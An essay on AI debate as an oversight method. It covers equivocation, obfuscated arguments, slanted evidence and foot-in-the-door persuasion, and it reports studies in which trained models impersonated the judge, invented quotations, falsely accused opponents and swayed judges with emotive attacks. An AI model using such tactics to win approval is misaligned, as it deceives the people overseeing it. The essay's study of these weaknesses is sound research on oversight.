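A sorites argument can mislead people without anyone intending it, but in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, dishonest debaters exploited unclear phrases on purpose. Such a debater claims X, adds that X implies Y, and concludes Y. X has a weak reading, which is true but doesn't imply Y, and a strong reading, which implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes X, the debater claims to have meant the weak reading, and if the opponent disputes the implication, the strong one. A judge who checks each step separately can accept both.

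One question concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The ice alone displaces more water once the air has gone, but the ice and air together displace the same amount as before, so the air's escape does not make the water spill. The debater could defend the claim about displacement by using "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, then defend the claim about spilling by using it to mean the ice and air together.

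The judge can't rule against every debater who speaks ambiguously, because debaters had only 250 characters for an argument and honest ones were ambiguous too. Dividing an argument into small pieces makes the problem worse, because each piece loses the context that would have made its meaning clear. An honest debater could explain that the other side had switched meanings, but judges did not reliably follow the explanation. Barnes and colleagues expected more trouble with less familiar concepts, since volume and displacement are fairly easy ones.

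Their repair is to save a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can cross-examine that copy later in the debate. The copy has no information about what has happened since, including which part of the argument the opponent chose to attack, so it can't pick whichever meaning is convenient. The opponent may ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

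In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copies give different answers, the judge sees the contradiction.

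The debate about prime numbers up to 20 contained a smaller trap of the same sort. The dishonest debater claimed that there were two primes "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5. If the range starts after 5, then 5 is counted only once, but the claim is false. Under cross-examination the debater chose the second reading and lost because the count was wrong.

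In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and that most complexity theorists believe is much larger. Barnes and colleagues also found cross-examination promising in practice, but they thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. For example, a debater might reply that a question is badly framed and has no true or false answer. They respond that a debater who won't commit to a claim shouldn't be able to use it later, and that the opponent can show the judge the evasive reply. The outcome is less clear when a concept is too complicated to define precisely in the space available, because several readings may remain after every question.

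Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater gains if its opponent can't predict its answers, but its copies must agree with one another, and the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which teammates must make the same move but can't secretly agree on it. They think the game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one team would want to change its own.

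Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the researchers devised two substitutes. One allowed a debater who got a surprising answer to go back to where the disputed term first appeared and continue from there. This required good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In the other, which *Debate update* also describes, the questions went to a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. That encouraged debaters to write clear notes about what they meant. Developers can copy an AI debater, so they can question the saved copy directly.

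In consultancy, the manager would have to cross-examine the agent herself. She could restore it to its state after step three and ask what it means by "layout". An agent that had planned all twenty steps might already know which definition it would need later, but she would at least have a definition to compare with the word's use in step fourteen.

### True claims with a misleading implication

Even without an ambiguous word, dishonest debaters could break a problem down in the wrong way and then say only true things about the parts. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute and would lose with any of them, because each was true.

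The agent's case for the update could have this fault. Suppose none of the changed files contains network code, and the security test examines only login and network code. It doesn't follow that the test would find nothing, because the new invoice template includes the web address of a logo, and older code elsewhere will now fetch that logo from an outside server every time a customer opens an invoice. The agent has described what the changed files contain but not what they cause other code to do.

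*Debate update* also gives a repair for this, which is to add a question to each round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can dispute that question instead of one of the true claims. In the example, Bob could accept everything Alice said about the files and argue that it doesn't settle what the test would find.

The extra question lets the honest debater raise the missing link, but the judge still has to recognise that it is missing. This is harder once the judge has started thinking about the problem in the dishonest debater's terms. Barnes and colleagues found that debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest side made a compelling case and the honest side could only attack it, so they had both sides present their own arguments at the same time. The extra question also does little to help an honest debater who is sure that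 something is wrong but can't say what, which became the main problem in the 2020 trials.

### Links that the reader supplies

Someone making an argument can also leave the last step unstated and rely on the reader to add it. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether language models add the missing step. They used 1,090 false or unverified rumours about six events discussed on Twitter, such as the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the siege of a café in Sydney. For each rumour, 14 models read a series of posts built from accurate reports, none of which presented the rumour as an established fact. Each model first wrote down what it thought the posts showed, without knowing which rumour was being tested. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. Each model did this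 five times per rumour.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In the *Charlie Hebdo* case, the posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the start of the attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. In the Sydney case, the number 13 appeared near reports about hostages, and a model took it as the number of hostages.

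Some of the leaps were small. One rumour was that the Germanwings flight that crashed in 2015 had disappeared from radar at 9:39. The posts reported that the radar signal was lost and gave a timestamp of 9:39, and many careful readers would infer that the signal was lost at that time. The acceptance rate therefore covers a range of errors, from reasonable guesses stated too firmly to conclusions with little support.

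Further review did not remove the problem. A majority vote across five runs of a model still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model, which read the original posts and all five reports, accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The five reports drew on the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence. Asking two small models to reason step by step made them accept more of the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours.

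The posts seem to have worked mainly in combination. In a separate test on 223 misleading series, Hu and colleagues removed the post that had the strongest effect when a model read it alone. This reversed an acceptance in 15.5% of the series on average, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. Inserting the same influential posts into ordinary reports of the event did not consistently make the models more likely to believe the rumour. A reviewer who inspected the posts one at a time would therefore have had trouble finding the cause.

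The readers in this experiment were language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and most were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a human release manager or to the strongest current models. In invented worlds where the researchers could check exactly what the posts established, three models accepted at least 96% of the conclusions that the posts supported. Distrusting every inference would be a poor defence because a model would then reject those conclusions too. Hu and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks for direct support.

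### A correct verdict with a slanted argument

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still pick up another belief from the argument that nobody examined. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can correctly show that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge may then form a view about who is to blame, even though she never had to decide why the bridge was damaged.

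The paper analyses a mathematical model of a debate with many rounds. Honest estimates vary a little, so the opponent can successfully object only when a statement is clearly wrong. A debater can therefore slant each statement slightly in the same direction without giving the opponent grounds to object. The slants are too small to affect the verdict much, but over enough rounds they can convey a lot about the other matter.

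The proposed remedy is to let the opponent challenge several rounds together. Honest errors fall on both sides of the truth and mostly cancel out, so a steady lean shows up in the average. The remedy leaves less room for slanting but gives the judge more to check. The proof covers only slanting in which the debater shifts its estimates by a steady amount, and the researchers did not test the remedy on people or language models.

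## Flaws that neither debater can locate

Sometimes an honest debater can't point the judge to a specific error, such as a switch in the meaning of "iceberg". Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false, so at least one of her thousand steps must be wrong, but neither of them knows which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

An ordinary hidden flaw differs from one in an obfuscated argument because somebody knows where it is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice, but Moses knew which phrases mattered, and a rival with the same legal skill could have found them. Equal skill doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, since even its author couldn't find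 the flaw.

### The 2020 trials

*Debate update* describes how Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered the problem while testing debate with human debaters in place of AI systems. The debaters argued about physics problems, including the iceberg problem and others about a circular train track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge knew less physics than either.

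The first judges came from Positly, an online service that recruits people for studies, and many judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only judges who got all five critical-reasoning questions right. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be about something they couldn't work out alone. A "question-definer" who hadn't seen the debate settled disputes about what a problem meant. Debaters also had to give up a little of their score to choose which claim to pursue, so that a losing debater couldn't keep raising the same question forever.

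Even with these rules and the repairs for ambiguous words and misleading implications, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument existed for every physics problem they were studying.

The arguments were drawn as trees. One tree has the dishonest answer, "It speeds up", at the top. Below it are two subquestions, and the dishonest debater's answers to them are together supposed to imply the answer above. Each of these splits again in the same way. A tree is flawed if the answers at some point don't imply the one above them, or if one of the answers is plainly worse than the honest one. An honest debater has to decide at the first split which half to attack, but nothing in these trees showed which half held the mistake. The only dependable way to find it was to check every point in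 the tree, so the honest debater's best reply was that each step had a small chance of being wrong and that at least one of them was.

One reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater's probabilities were exactly those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and learned that nobody had tested this systematically. The evidence from 2020 therefore consists of worked examples and the judgement of the people who built them, and it doesn't show how often such arguments defeat an honest expert.

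Someone can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by reasoning step by step and knowledge gained by seeing many examples. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may see the answer at once, but that instinct is little help in finding the flaw in an argument built from unfamiliar pieces.

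The same could happen with the software update. Suppose Bob has seen thousands of updates and knows that this kind nearly always fails the security test. Alice goes through 1,000 functions in the company's code and claims that each one handles the new invoices safely. Bob concludes from experience that at least one of those claims is false, but he can't tell which.

### Two claims about a very large number

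The simplest example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A widely used form of encryption depends on the difficulty of finding such primes from their product. Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says yes, and can prove it without finding a factor. In a simple version of the test, the debater raises 2 to the power N − 1 and divides the result by N. If N is an odd prime, the remainder is always 1. For 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. Stronger tests are quick even for huge numbers. The honest debater argues in two steps, first that a certain lemma is true, and then that the lemma implies that any number that fails the test is composite, meaning not prime.

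The dishonest debater says no, chooses some number X, and claims in two steps that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. These steps can't both be true, but to say reliably which one is false, the honest debater would have to know roughly where the factors are. A debater who could do this for any X could find the smaller factor by repeatedly halving the range. That factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so about 1,024 answers would be enough. Reliably objecting to the right step would therefore amount to factoring the number.

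If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can split the chosen range again. In the version in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate, Alice divides the numbers up to the one in question into many intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Because the number has only two prime factors, at most two of these claims are false, however many intervals there are.

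The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint, saying, "I don't know which step of your proof is wrong, but one of them must be." A judge who can't follow either proof hears the same objection from both sides.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat a real debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas anyone would expect the search for a factor to fail. They offer the example as a simple illustration and think the physics arguments are harder to tell apart. They also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

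*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another way to expose the dishonest side. Bob multiplies two large primes of his own choosing and shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy claims that the number has no factors, Bob reveals them. A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". That answer would count against Alice's claims about the original number only if the two problems were equally hard, and according to the reply, nobody knew how to state this requirement in a useful way. Bob also can't always create a problem whose answer he already knows. The post's counterexample is proof-of-work puzzles, where making up a convincing puzzle with a known solution is itself too hard.

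### Why spot checks fail

The manager could ignore both debaters and check steps at random. If one of Alice's 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 50 gives the manager a 5% chance of finding it. The manager would need to check 500 steps for a 50% chance and 950 for a 95% chance.

Fifty clean checks are also very weak evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose the manager initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have one flaw or none. If all 50 steps pass, her confidence that it has none should rise from 50% to about 51%.

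Letting Bob choose the step helps only if he knows something about where the flaw is. In a recursive debate where every claim splits in two, if Bob has to guess at each split, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the single faulty step after ten rounds. The judge will almost certainly see a true step and rule for Alice.

If neither debater can locate a flaw, recursive debate also loses the efficiency that made it attractive. Suppose an AI system's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining any one of them to a person takes another 1,000. The full explanation has a million steps. A recursive debate needs only about 2,000, because Alice writes out the first 1,000 and then explains only the step that Bob disputes. If Bob doesn't know which step to dispute, Alice has to explain them all, and the total is a million again.

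Picking steps more cleverly won't solve the problem in general. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on the work needed to find a flaw when the debaters can discover human judgements only by asking for them. If an argument needs all its steps, finding a flaw takes at least roughly as much work as checking them all.

Random checks work much better when a single error can't invalidate the argument. If Alice's conclusion can be false only when at least 20 of her 1,000 steps are wrong, then 50 random checks have about a 65% chance of finding an error when the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when nobody can locate flaws in an argument, a judge can trust it only if it is small enough to search or would take many flaws to fail. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

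### Honest arguments with the same shape

A judge who rejected every long argument that depends on all its steps would reject many good ones. Barnes and Christiano drew argument trees for correct answers to physics problems, and each tree had about 30 points with less than half of the argument expanded. In the tree for a problem about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a step simple enough to judge. If the judge had ruled on one of the other branches, the honest debater would probably have lost, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the air.

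The disagreements at the bottom of the debates were also tiny. In the largest, one debater gave a claim a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to rule for the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of anyone.

The judge must be very sure of each step because small doubts add up. For a 30-step argument to guarantee 90% confidence in its conclusion, her doubt about each step must average no more than a third of a percentage point. If she is only 98% sure of each step in a sound argument, she cannot tell it from a false one whose steps she would also put at 98%.

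Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities, rewarded them for accuracy, and let them make one answer depend on another. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater could say that the first claim is 50% likely and that the second is certainly false if the first is true. This means exactly that one of them must be wrong. But with one flaw hidden among 1,000 steps, Bob would put the first step at 99.9% and Alice would put it at 100%. A human judge can't tell which probability is right by looking at the step.

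They considered two other warning signs, but neither is reliable. The first is that an obfuscated argument isn't the debater's real reason for holding a view, so perhaps the judge could ask for the real reason. But honest experts can't always give theirs. An expert may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer because of long experience, yet be unable to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step and that would justify the same confidence. The second sign is length, but honest argument trees can be long too.

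Bob might still win if he could convince the judge that nobody would find a flaw in an argument like Alice's even if it had one. He can sometimes do this, as with factoring. In physics, his only reason may be that he has solved many problems and this approach feels messy, which the judge cannot check.

Iterated amplification, another proposed method of oversight, has the same problem. It has copies of a model answer subquestions and combines their answers. If the model can't answer some of the subquestions, the combined result can be wrong, and people can't always tell a bad set from a good one without examining the whole tree of subquestions.

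People disagree about how often such arguments are available. In the discussion below *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter suggested that they may be hard to make outside special cases, because the chance of error has to be spread thinly over many steps and a lie may soon lead to a contradiction. The reply was that weak versions are common. If the task is to find the best of something, Alice can stop early, knowing that more work would turn up a better answer, but Bob can usually find one by working longer. Factoring is much worse for him because there are no intermediate answers between having no factor and having one, so a little more work doesn't help.

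### What debate can settle in theory

Mathematical results had suggested that debate could handle enormous arguments. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Researchers hoped that debate would reward the right answer if a person could understand each step of some argument for it, even if nobody could read the whole argument.

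*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) shows that the judge would also have to read very little. The measure is debate query complexity, the number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must look at to decide a debate correctly.

A debate might concern a question that a circuit of a million logic gates can answer. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, names one gate whose output he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits and the three bits Alice gave for that gate's two inputs and output, or 23 bits in all. If Alice has written that an AND gate turned a 1 and a 0 into a 1, the judge can see the mistake immediately.

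The same trick works on a whole debate. Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have made to decide the winner, and Bob points to an error in it. The number of bits the judge needs to read then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The problems that debate can settle with so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed hint for each question length. For a question a million bits long, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries. That number can't go much lower if every bit of the question can affect the answer, because the judge then needs at least about the logarithm of the question's length.

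All of this depends on Bob pointing to the right place. With a million gates, he can find it by recomputing each one. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, though, the debaters must first play a long game of moves and replies without a mistake, and the proof assumes they have unlimited computing power to do so. The February paper lists the case of debaters with realistic limits as an open problem.

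*Debate update* gives a much weaker result for an honest debater with limited computing power. If the debaters can do only what an ordinary computer can do in a reasonable (polynomial) time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur). In MA, a powerful but untrustworthy Merlin hands over one written proof, and Arthur checks it with a limited computer and some coin flips, which the similar class NP does not allow. In practice, this means the debater must be able to write out the entire argument.

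MA is still worth having, because an AI system can write and check arguments far too long for a person to read, and an opponent that can search the whole text can direct the judge to a faulty step. One reader of *Debate update* proposed something similar, in which each side writes out its full case and the other quotes from it. According to the reply, this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but it works only for arguments short enough to write down. Settling for MA therefore means giving up the hope of trusting an argument much larger than the computation used to train the debaters.

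### A judge who is never swayed

Obfuscated arguments would still be a problem if the judge were immune to persuasion. A release manager might forget each answer as soon as she gives it, ignore confident language, and rule correctly on every step she sees. If Bob picks one of Alice's 999 sound steps, the manager will correctly find it sound, and the update will ship without the test through no error of judgement on her part.

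Persuasion can also work without obfuscation. A judge may accept a flawed argument even after an opponent has pointed out the flaw in plain words. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two problems by counting wrong verdicts alone. They would also have to record whether the opponent could find the flaw.

### Evidence from trained models

Theorists treat obfuscated arguments as one of the main obstacles to debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines what a case for the safety of an AI system trained by debate would need, and includes a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their paper on prover-estimator debate that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in 2020 and that training may well tend towards it in some settings. But the debaters in 2020 were people, some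 of whom were helping to design the rules and had good reason to look for weaknesses. Their use of the strategy shows that clever debaters can find it, but is much weaker evidence that a model would learn it from being rewarded for winning.

There is little evidence from 2025 or 2026 that trained models learn to make arguments with flaws that neither debater can locate. In training experiments, they mostly learned cruder tactics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini family on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When it had no opponent, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. When it played the critic in front of an even weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the other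 side of misreading the question. An honest opponent could expose an invented quotation by pointing to the original.

In a separate, slightly more relevant test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to set the critic's reward. A critic rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved slowly. The second critic's position would resemble Bob's if it could recognise a wrong answer but couldn't show the judge that it was wrong. However, Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too noisy or stubborn, and they scored verdicts on final answers, so the test doesn't show whether the critic could have named the faulty step.

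*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, from July 2026, describes a critic that learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, so the critic won debates in which there was no flaw to locate.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models with the prover-estimator rules, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had designed to counter obfuscation. The models barely learned to debate. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimated probabilities stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou used shallow trees, didn't build a set of arguments with hidden flaws, and didn't measure obfuscation, so the models' failure isn't evidence of how common obfuscation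 is.

Research on AI-written proofs provides some indirect evidence, since a flaw in a proof can also go unnoticed among many good steps. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a model checking a competition proof accepted a general claim that the proof had established for only one input. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI critic that passed a solution that relied on a technical assertion its references didn't prove. Human readers found the flaw in both cases, so these flaws were missed rather than obfuscated.

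Researchers could still mistake a missed flaw for obfuscation, because the two debaters are often copies of one model, as they were for Kenton and colleagues. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems, reports that an early version used the same model to write and check proofs in separate sessions, and that the model often overlooked subtle flaws in its own work. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) reports that models judge their own proofs poorly but judge another model's competently. If Alice and Bob share a blind spot, neither will find a flaw that a different model might spot quickly. To show that a trained model's argument was truly obfuscated, researchers would have to give the argument to other models and to human experts, and find that they couldn't locate the flaw either.

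## Whether agreeing to small steps changes what people accept later

When the release manager reaches the agent's twentieth step, she has already agreed to nineteen. Those steps may have given her reasons to accept the conclusion, but the habit of agreeing may also have made her more likely to accept the next step, whatever the earlier ones were about. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1960s as the foot-in-the-door effect. Nearly all their experiments concern favours, such as answering a survey or giving to charity, so the results apply only indirectly to someone judging an argument.

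### Two experiments in Palo Alto

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, reported two experiments on residents of Palo Alto, California. For the first, a man who said he was from a consumers' group telephoned 156 women picked from the phone book. He asked some of them to answer a few questions about the soaps they used, and put the questions to those who agreed. He asked others for the same favour but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would call if he needed them. He told another group only about the organisation. Three days later he rang these women again, along with a control group he had never called, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house counting and classifying the household products.

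Of the women he had first asked to answer questions, 52.8% agreed to the visit, compared with about 22% of the control group. The figure was 33.3% for women he had asked to agree to questions but never questioned, and 27.8% for women to whom he had only described the organisation.

A judge who accepts a step of an argument is most like the women who agreed to answer questions but never had to answer them. Their rate of agreeing to the later request was about 11 percentage points above the control group's, or four more women out of 36. Dolinski (2016) notes in *Techniques of Social Influence* that this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the effect appeared only when the women had done the small favour.

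About a third of the women refused even the questions about soap, and none of them later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser still included them in the results, as Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* notes. This was the right choice, because leaving them out would have kept only the more obliging women. In the whole group, 52.8% agreed to the visit, which is about 79% of the two thirds who had agreed to the questions. Comparing that 79% with the control group's 22% would be unfair, because the control group must have included women who would have refused the questions. If they made up a third of that group too, and would also have refused the visit, the fair comparison is with the 33% of the remaining control women who agreed to it.

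In the more famous experiment, researchers went from house to house with a small request. They asked each resident either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, in support of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different researcher, who didn't know which request each household had heard, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would hide most of the house.

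| Small request | People approached | Agreed to the huge sign |
|---|---|---|
| Display a small safe-driving sign | 25 | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition for safe driving | 23 | 47.8% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 21 | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

These percentages again include everyone the researchers approached, whether or not they granted the small request. A textbook from W. W. Norton says that nearly all the residents agreed to the small safe-driving sign, but Macmillan Learning found no such figure in the 1966 paper. Freedman and Fraser reported only that people agreed to the four small requests at similar rates.

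The groups were also small, and the 76% is 19 of 25 people. The researchers made the same small request of everyone on a block, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 25 people from a few blocks provide less evidence than 25 people from all over the city.

Signing the petition about California's beauty gives nobody a reason to put a road-safety sign in their yard, yet 47.4% of the people who received the petition request later accepted the sign. If the effect is real, it doesn't depend on people inferring one thing from another, so a dishonest agent could benefit from early agreement on points unrelated to its conclusion.

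### A weaker effect in later studies

Other researchers have found the effect in fundraising campaigns, telephone surveys and requests to strangers. In one of Dolinski's experiments, a man asked passers-by the way to a street that did not exist. About 100 metres further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag for a few minutes. Of the people the man had approached, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people who met only the woman. Trying to help the man seems to have been enough to make people more likely to agree, even though they had not managed to help him.

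Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found smaller effects. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) found a weak effect overall, and nearly half of the studies it reviewed had found no effect or a reversed one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) found a correlation between the tactic and compliance of only 0.17, even under the best conditions. If about half of all people grant the large request, that correlation means the tactic raises agreement from roughly 41.5% to 58.5%, a difference of 17 points, compared with 59 points in the road-sign experiment.

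Dillard and colleagues also found that the tactic worked only when the request served a good cause. Many people would like to help with road safety or cancer research. The release manager has no similar wish to let an update skip its security test, although she may want to help the colleagues waiting for the update.

No study since has found effects as large as those from 1966. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) describe repeating the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to comply in general.

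The request itself may be part of the reason. Macmillan Learning doubts that any woman today would let five or six strange men into her home because of a phone call. If nearly everyone refuses, an earlier small favour can't make much difference. So the replication is weak evidence against the effect in general, but a good reason not to apply percentages from California in 1966 to an office in 2026.

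### Why one yes might lead to another

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request begin to see themselves as the kind of person who helps. The psychologist Daryl Bem developed this idea into self-perception theory, according to which people often infer their attitudes from what they do, as an outsider would. Someone who watches soap operas every day may conclude that she likes them, but she wouldn't if a research company were paying her to watch.

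Dolinski describes a test by Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir that used payment in this way. They telephoned people and asked them to spend five minutes discussing pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had taken part for nothing, 64.3% agreed, compared with 45% of people who had received no earlier call and 33.3% of those who had been offered money. The money seems to have given the last group another explanation for having helped.

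In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham (1975) tested whether the theory also applies to refusals. They asked some people to answer eight questions by telephone, which almost anyone would do, and others to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. A caller for a different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Compared with people who heard only this last request, those who had agreed to eight questions were more willing, and those who had refused 50 were less willing. People seem to have drawn conclusions about themselves from refusing as well as from agreeing.

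Other findings conflict with the theory. People should learn more about themselves from doing a bigger favour than a trivial one, so the bigger favour should have a stronger effect on the next request. Dillard and colleagues found no such pattern and considered the theory seriously flawed. Dolinski (2009) reported another result that he called a serious challenge to it. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, still defends the theory and suggests that "foot-in-the-door" may refer to two tactics that work through different mechanisms.

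If self-perception is the main cause, the release manager is fairly safe. Answering the agent's questions is her job, so she can easily attribute each yes to the job rather than to her character. She would be at more risk if she had volunteered to help the agent, or had begun to think of herself as someone who doesn't hold up releases.

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that no single cause is enough to explain why agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. He lists six: self-perception, conformity, attributions (the explanations people find for behaviour), consistency (the wish to behave in line with what they have done before), commitment (the sense of being bound to something after agreeing to it) and reactance. Reactance works in the opposite direction, because people who feel pushed may refuse in order to protect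 their freedom.

An account in which some processes increase compliance and others reduce it can explain why the tactic succeeds in one study and backfires in another. It could also explain almost any result after the fact, so it is useful only if it predicts which processes will be stronger. Burger identifies conditions that should make the effect more likely, and researchers have tested some of them directly.

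Research on cognitive dissonance raises a related doubt about consistency. The theory holds that people who freely act against their own views feel discomfort, and often change those views to relieve it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) tested this on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, some wrote one with little sense of choice, and others wrote a neutral essay.

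Contrary to the theory, freedom of choice made no significant difference to people's attitudes afterwards. But people who wrote against their own opinion changed their attitudes more than those who wrote the neutral essay. Perhaps they thought of new arguments while writing, and some of these persuaded them. If so, requiring the manager to write a justification for each approval may change her mind more than letting her tick a box, for reasons that have little to do with wanting to look consistent.

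### When the same person asks again at once

In the road-sign experiment, a different person made the second request two weeks later, whereas a debater or AI adviser usually presents one step after another without stopping. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) tested whether the delay and the change of person matter. After people had agreed to a small request, either the same person or someone else made a larger one, immediately or two days later. A control group heard only the large request.

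In three of the four combinations, people were more likely to agree than the control group was. But they were less likely to agree when the same person made the second request straight away. They may have felt they had already done their share, or noticed that the first request was meant to lead to more.

*When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) also mentions earlier evidence that too short a delay can produce resistance and greatly weaken the effect, and that the tactic can work better on people with a strong preference for consistency. So some judges in a group could become more agreeable with each step while others become more stubborn, and the group's average would hide both changes.

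A rapid series of requests can still work, despite Chartrand and colleagues' result. Dolinski describes an experiment by Peter Reingen, who asked students for a charitable donation and did better when he had first asked them a few survey questions in the same conversation. Dillard and colleagues' meta-analysis found that the length of the delay between requests made no overall difference. But delay might matter only when the same person makes both requests, and including studies with two requesters would obscure that effect.

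This evidence is mildly reassuring for debate. The tactic is most likely to annoy people when used as an AI adviser would use it, asking for twenty agreements in ten minutes, and if an opponent is present, the judge also hears someone object. The evidence is less reassuring for a review spread over several days. Suppose one agent gets the manager to approve the list of changed files on Monday, and on Wednesday another agent asks her to let the update skip the test. Chartrand and colleagues found that a new requester and a two-day gap are conditions in which the earlier agreement makes people more likely to accept the later request.

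### Raising the price after a decision

Salespeople use a related tactic called the low-ball procedure, which does work when the same person continues without a break. A customer agrees to buy a car, and the salesperson then claims to have discovered that it will cost $500 more. Only the price of the agreed purchase changes, whereas the large request in the foot-in-the-door tactic is a new one.

*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 published comparisons and found that 53.7% of people accepted worse terms after first agreeing to better ones, compared with 32.6% of people who heard the worse terms at the outset. The real effect may be smaller, because the review left out unpublished studies and researchers often don't publish failed experiments.

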